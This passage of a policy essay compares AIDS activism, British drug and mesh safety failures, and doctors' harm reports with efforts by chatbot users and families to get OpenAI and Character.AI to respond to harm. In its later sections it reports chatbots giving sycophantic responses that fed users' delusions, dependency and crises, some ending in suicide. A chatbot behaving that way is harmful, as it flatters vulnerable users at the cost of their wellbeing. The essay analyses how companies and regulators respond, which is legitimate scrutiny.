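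Two weeks later, a few activists met with FDA officials. They had dozens of demands but raised only the handful that mattered most for that meeting. By then they also understood the science and the bureaucracy. Mark Harrington, who was writing film scripts when he joined ACT UP, had stayed up one night listing the scientific and bureaucratic words he didn't know. The list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Activists often started with a single trial that patients had been asked to join, then worked backwards to learn how the drug acted, how the virus reproduced and who approved the research.

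They made mistakes at first. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers contained inaccuracies he would have punished a medical student for. He later considered Harrington an important contributor.

Activists soon turned from the FDA to the trials. Terry Sutton wanted to join a trial of a drug that might stop an infection from blinding him, but the researchers excluded anyone who had already taken another drug for it. They wanted similar patients so that only the new drug could explain a difference in results. Patients desperate for treatment had good reason to break such rules. In 1988 Martin Delaney, who ran a treatment information group in San Francisco, told a meeting of infectious disease specialists that patients were bribing their way into trials, secretly taking other drugs and pooling their pills so that nobody got only placebo.

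This kind of cheating can hide a drug's benefit. Suppose 30% of patients on placebo would die within a year, and 15% on the drug. If a third of the placebo group secretly take the drug, deaths in that group fall to 25%. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10, and researchers need about twice as many patients to detect it. Looser rules could therefore improve the data as well as treat patients more kindly.

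Epstein (1995) reports in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* that some doctors and statisticians already preferred trials that resembled ordinary medical practice. AIDS activists sided with them, and together they won broader entry rules, a wider mix of participants and permission to take other medicines during a trial. Anthony Fauci, who headed the federal institute responsible for most of these trials, has since conceded in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career* that the old approach was rigid and ill-suited to HIV, and that the activists knew it.

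People with AIDS and their doctors also ran trials. Pentamidine, inhaled as a mist, can prevent a pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. Government researchers rated it a high priority in February 1987 but did not start recruiting patients until June 1988. In May 1987 activists asked Fauci to recommend the drug without waiting for a trial, and he refused because nobody had data showing that it worked. A New York organisation in which patients helped choose and plan the research then tested it, as did a network of San Francisco doctors, who compared three doses without a placebo group. FDA staff reviewed the New York group's methods and paperwork. In 1989 the agency approved the drug for this use, its first approval based solely on research done in the community.

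Activists changed access to drugs as well as trials, though it is harder to say how much of that change they caused. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* lists new rules in 1987, 1988 and 1990 that let patients obtain experimental drugs outside trials or sped up approval. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits ACT UP's confrontations with speeding up approvals by two years or more. But the FDA announced its 1987 plan in March, when ACT UP had barely begun. Conservatives at the Heritage Foundation and The Wall Street Journal, who had allies in the White House, were also pressing for weaker drug regulation.

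### Protest or expertise

Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) argue in *Virtual diversity* that what the activists learned was crucial. In their view, protest may have made scientists look at the activists' claims, but researchers would not have changed their methods if the activists had been unable to propose workable trials. They contrast this with Epstein, who they say considers political activism decisive.

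Epstein writes that the activists sometimes needed "political muscle" but did not succeed simply through it, and he considers learning the science their most important tactic. He also gives weight to their power over the trials. Researchers needed patients to enrol and follow the rules, and they came to believe that the activists spoke for those patients and could bring hundreds of angry people onto the street.

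The pentamidine case supports Collins and colleagues, since Fauci turned down a plea but the FDA accepted data. However, two of their other examples show that people can change policy without expertise. Parents who blamed the MMR vaccine got enough attention to bring vaccination rates down. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa refused to distribute antiretroviral drugs because he trusted fringe scientists who thought they were unsafe, and many babies were born with HIV as a result. Pressure can evidently be enough to get action, though expertise makes it more likely that the action is right.

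Few affected communities could repeat what ACT UP did. Its leading members were mostly well-educated, middle-class white men, and gay communities already had organisations, newspapers and doctors of their own. The leaders' expertise also set them apart from other patients, and one activist later told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Collins and colleagues therefore want scientists to do most of the learning by spending long enough with affected people to understand what they know. Steven Adler did something like this when he read all of Allan Brooks's transcripts, but he had already left OpenAI.

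The Human Line also lacks the AIDS activists' strongest leverage, which was that the government needed patients to run its trials. OpenAI can train, test and sell a model without help from anyone who has been through a spiral.

### Primodos, valproate and pelvic mesh

In Britain, three groups of patients spent years trying to get a response. The *Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review report* (2020) examined how the health system had treated them. Baroness Cumberlege, a former health minister, chaired the review.

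| Product | Early warning | Main British action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primodos | 1967 | Left the market in the late 1970s | about 10 years |
| Sodium valproate | 1980s | Strict limits for women and girls in 2018 | about 30 years |
| Pelvic mesh | 2008 | Halt in 2018 | about 10 years |

Primodos was a hormone pill that doctors used as a pregnancy test. A woman who bled after taking it was not pregnant. In 1967 the paediatrician Isabel Gal published evidence linking such tests to spina bifida. The company stopped recommending Primodos as a pregnancy test in 1970, but doctors kept giving it out because it was still sold for missed periods. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* (Olszynko-Gryn, Bjørvik and colleagues, 2018) notes that the pill stayed on the British market for about a decade after the first warning.

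Whether Primodos harmed any babies is still in dispute. Some babies have birth defects even when their mothers did not take Primodos, so a mother could not show from her own case that the drug was responsible. A government working group concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link with birth defects, miscarriage or stillbirth, according to *Evaluation of review of transient embryonic hypoxia and teratogenicity*. But *A bitter pill* (2024), a report by a cross-party group of MPs (the APPG on Hormone Pregnancy Tests), emphasises Cumberlege's finding that the regulator should have withdrawn the tests after the 1967 warnings.

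Both conclusions could be right. Women in 1967 could have had a urine test instead, so they would have lost very little if Primodos had been withdrawn, and even weak evidence that it caused birth defects was reason enough to withdraw it. The distinction still mattered to the families, because the government and the manufacturers relied on the working group's findings to have a compensation claim struck out in 2023. The MPs now want an independent review of those findings.

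Sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug, is the opposite case, because doctors have long agreed that it harms babies. *Failures in reproductive health policy* says the harm was confirmed in the 1980s and that up to 40% of exposures in pregnancy lead to significant physical or developmental problems. *Use of sodium valproate and other antiseizure drug treatments* puts major physical malformations at about 10%. Yet the British regulator waited until 2013 to advise against using it in pregnancy unless nothing else worked. In 2018 it barred the drug for any woman or girl able to have children unless she was on a pregnancy prevention programme. Shortly before that, doctors in England still wrote roughly 92,000 valproate prescriptions a year for girls and women of childbearing age. These women mainly complained that nobody had told them about the risk.

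Women with pelvic mesh had more trouble being believed. Surgeons implanted the synthetic mesh to treat incontinence or prolapse, in which the womb or another organ slips out of place. *Pain and other complications of pelvic mesh* reports that its use spread because of good results in hernia repair, without clinical trials. In 2008 the FDA told doctors to watch for complications and to warn patients about them. British hospital data later suggested that about 10% to 13% of women had complications within five years. Studies had recorded side effects poorly and followed patients too briefly, so a surgeon who doubted a woman's pain could find little published evidence that he was wrong. Many women told the Cumberlege review that doctors had attributed their symptoms to the menopause.

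Decisive action therefore took longest for the harm with the strongest proof of cause. Some of that delay is defensible, since valproate controls seizures that other drugs don't. But that doesn't excuse the failure to warn women, because a warning would have deprived nobody of treatment. The three cases show that a profession can accept that a harm is real and still do little about it for decades. We can't tell from them how often regulators ignore good evidence, because ministers chose them for their long history of patient complaints.

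The review made nine recommendations. A year later MPs debated a motion calling on the government to carry them out in full for all three groups (Parallel Parliament, *Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review*, 2021). England appointed a patient safety commissioner in 2022. In February 2024 she proposed payments for people harmed by valproate or mesh, but the government had left Primodos out of her remit.

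### Doctors who report harm

Professionals who report harm can also meet resistance, even though they have the right qualifications and know how to publish. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) followed 18 clinicians who had reported grave harms from 15 drugs and one device, all big sellers. Eleven described personal or professional repercussions. Five said that company executives had threatened them, three were sued or threatened with a lawsuit, and one lost a university post. FDA staff also turned down five clinicians' requests to present their findings at advisory meetings.

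Most of these clinicians seem to have been right. Other researchers published follow-up studies of 14 of the harms and confirmed 13. But a company had a lot to lose by agreeing with them. Annual sales of the products fell from $29.1 billion before the FDA's hearings to $4.9 billion afterwards, a drop of 83% (the paper gives 94%).

Two cardiologists, in Minnesota and North Dakota, separately told the maker of a weight-loss drug combination that patients were developing damaged heart valves. Company employees reportedly told both that the drugs were an unlikely cause. In 1997 the cardiologists published their cases together, and the drugs came off the market that year. The company had known about both sets of cases before the doctors could compare them, much as OpenAI had Brooks's complaint and thousands of similar conversations.

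The study gives conflicting figures for how long warnings took. According to its abstract, the FDA added its strongest warnings a median of 7.5 years after the clinicians' reports. But in the results, 10 of 13 warnings came in the same year as the report or the next. The longer figure probably measures the time since the drug's approval. Even the shorter delay is weak evidence about reporting in general, because Bennett and colleagues included only harms that had reached an FDA hearing, which left out doctors whose reports never got that far.

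### Companies, courts and legislators

Chatbot users and their families have tried most of the same channels. The main responses since August 2025 are as follows.

| Date | Response | Link to affected people's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI describes changes to how ChatGPT handles crises | Came as Adam Raine's parents sued, quoting his chats |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots | A bereaved mother campaigned for it |
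| October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | The company mentioned parents' feedback, news reports and regulators |
| November 2025 | Seven new lawsuits against OpenAI | The Human Line referred some plaintiffs |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general write to chatbot developers | Came after users' reports, with no direct link established |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle several families' lawsuits | The families had relied on saved chats |
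| May 2026 | OpenAI adds safety summaries to ChatGPT | Came after users' reports, with no direct link established |

OpenAI made the less sycophantic GPT-5 its default model in August 2025 and improved the model's handling of delusions on 3 October, so the November lawsuits and the December letter cannot have caused those changes. Press reports about spirals, which had been appearing since the spring, could have. So could the company's own research or the ridicule that had forced it to withdraw an update in April. The Raine lawsuit came too late to affect the August model but could have affected the October update.

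Brooks's evidence stayed the same between the summer and November, but it became harder for OpenAI to ignore as he changed channels. The company's support team dismissed his offer of transcripts. OpenAI had to answer questions in public after The New York Times told his story, and it needed lawyers to respond when he sued.

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed the seven November lawsuits. The suits alleged dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and Brooks was one of the three surviving plaintiffs. An affected community's evidence has counted most directly in litigation, because the group supplied plaintiffs and a plaintiff's chat log can go straight into the complaint.

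Lawsuits have brought money and some changes, but no clear finding on whether the chatbots caused the harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and the company announced new safety features around the same time. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead. A settlement announced in January 2026 covered her case and those of families in several other states, but the companies did not publish the terms. As with Essure, a settlement doesn't show whether the product was to blame. The cases over GPT-4o have moved more slowly, and some were still in progress in April 2026.

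State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, can act without waiting for a plaintiff. In their December 2025 letter, 42 of them demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The wording matches what members of the Human Line had been describing for months, but officials could equally have taken it from newspapers or from the lawsuits filed a few weeks earlier. They acted before the best evidence was available, while the Stanford team was still collecting the logs for what it describes as the first in-depth study of such cases.

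Legislators have paid more attention to suicide and children than to delusions. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. Garcia publicly supported the bill. New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking since November 2025. Neither law does much for someone like Brooks, who was not suicidal, beyond requiring a reminder that he is talking to a machine.

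The reporting rules have the same gap. From July 2027, operators in California must tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will count referrals, but they won't show how many people were harmed or what happened to them afterwards. Another California law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but legislators designed it for catastrophes, and a typical case of a user spiralling into crisis would not qualify.

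Deaths of teenagers have led to more action than spirals have, although the evidence that a chatbot caused a particular suicide is no easier to interpret. A death is certain and terrible, and everyone understands why a parent is angry, whereas a spiral takes longer to explain.

### Acting too early and too late

If pressure moves companies faster than evidence does, they will sometimes act on complaints that turn out to be wrong. How much this matters depends on what the action costs. Let *p* be the probability that a product causes a harm, *H* the harm that acting would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or

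*p* > *C* / *H*

For Primodos, *C* was close to zero, so a small probability was enough to justify acting. For valproate, *C* depends on the action. It is close to zero for a clear warning, but high for taking the drug away from a woman whose seizures nothing else controls, because that could kill her.

*New valproate regulations, informed choice and seizure risk* argues that the British regulator, after decades in which officials told women too little about the drug, has now gone too far and risks limiting their choice too much. It predicts seizures in 30% to 40% of people with epilepsy who stop taking valproate and reports that some have already died because they or their doctors avoided it. If 1,000 women take the drug and 50 become pregnant in a year, 20 of their children would have significant problems at the highest estimate. If all 1,000 women stopped taking it, 300 to 400 would have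 seizures. A woman who does well on another drug should switch, but a rule that treats every woman alike will harm some of them.

AIDS activists disagreed about the same trade-off. In the early 1990s the FDA began approving some drugs on laboratory measures, such as immune cell counts, before anyone knew whether patients lived longer. By 1994 members of the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP in New York, were warning that companies could now sell mediocre drugs and neglect the promised follow-up studies. They had reason to worry, because longer studies of AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, had found that starting it early did not improve survival. Activists in San Francisco replied that patients needed options immediately, and accused the New Yorkers of thinking like scientists. More than 40 groups presented positions at an FDA meeting that September, and the agency kept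 the policy.

Both sides had a point, because the policy led patients to take toxic drugs for uncertain benefit but soon also brought them the protease inhibitors, which made AIDS treatable when combined with older drugs. Nobody could have known in 1994 which outcome would be more typical.

For chatbots, the rule supports acting early on measures that impose little burden. Some OpenAI staff had reasonable doubts about the company's study of heavy users, but those doubts were a poor reason to delay break reminders, which users could dismiss in a second. A company needs better evidence before it lets staff read private conversations, calls the police about a user or retires a model that many people depend on. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors falls in between. It probably protects some teenagers and takes a source of comfort from others, and the company could measure both effects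 by following those who lost access.

### Recording why companies act

The order of events can rule out a cause, but it can't show which of several earlier events led a company to act. To find out, researchers would need a file on each reported harm, opened when the first complaint arrives. The file would record who complained and through which channel, how strong the evidence was at that point, and how severe the harm was. It would also record the dates of any news story, lawsuit, official letter or new law, what the company did, who decided it, the reason they gave at the time, and whether the harm became less common.

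Suppose independent judges had graded the evidence for 40 complaints without knowing the outcome, and companies had acted on them as follows.

| | Lawsuit or major news story | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Weak evidence | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In this invented example, publicity or a lawsuit raises the chance of action by 60 percentage points, and strong evidence raises it by 20. An affected community with limited money would do better to contact a journalist than to improve its questionnaire. Regulators would learn that companies ignore seven out of ten well-founded complaints that nobody has publicised.

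To learn what makes companies and regulators act, researchers would have to compare complaints of similar severity, because lawyers and journalists choose the most severe cases. They would also have to include complaints that led to no action and faults that a company fixed quietly. Regulators could require developers to keep records of these complaints and fixes, just as drug companies must keep records of suspected reactions.

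The lawsuits against OpenAI could supply part of this record sooner. Plaintiffs' lawyers can demand internal emails and test results, which might show when staff first learned of spirals and what made them act. If the company offers to settle, the families would have to decide whether to take the money, knowing that those documents might then stay sealed.
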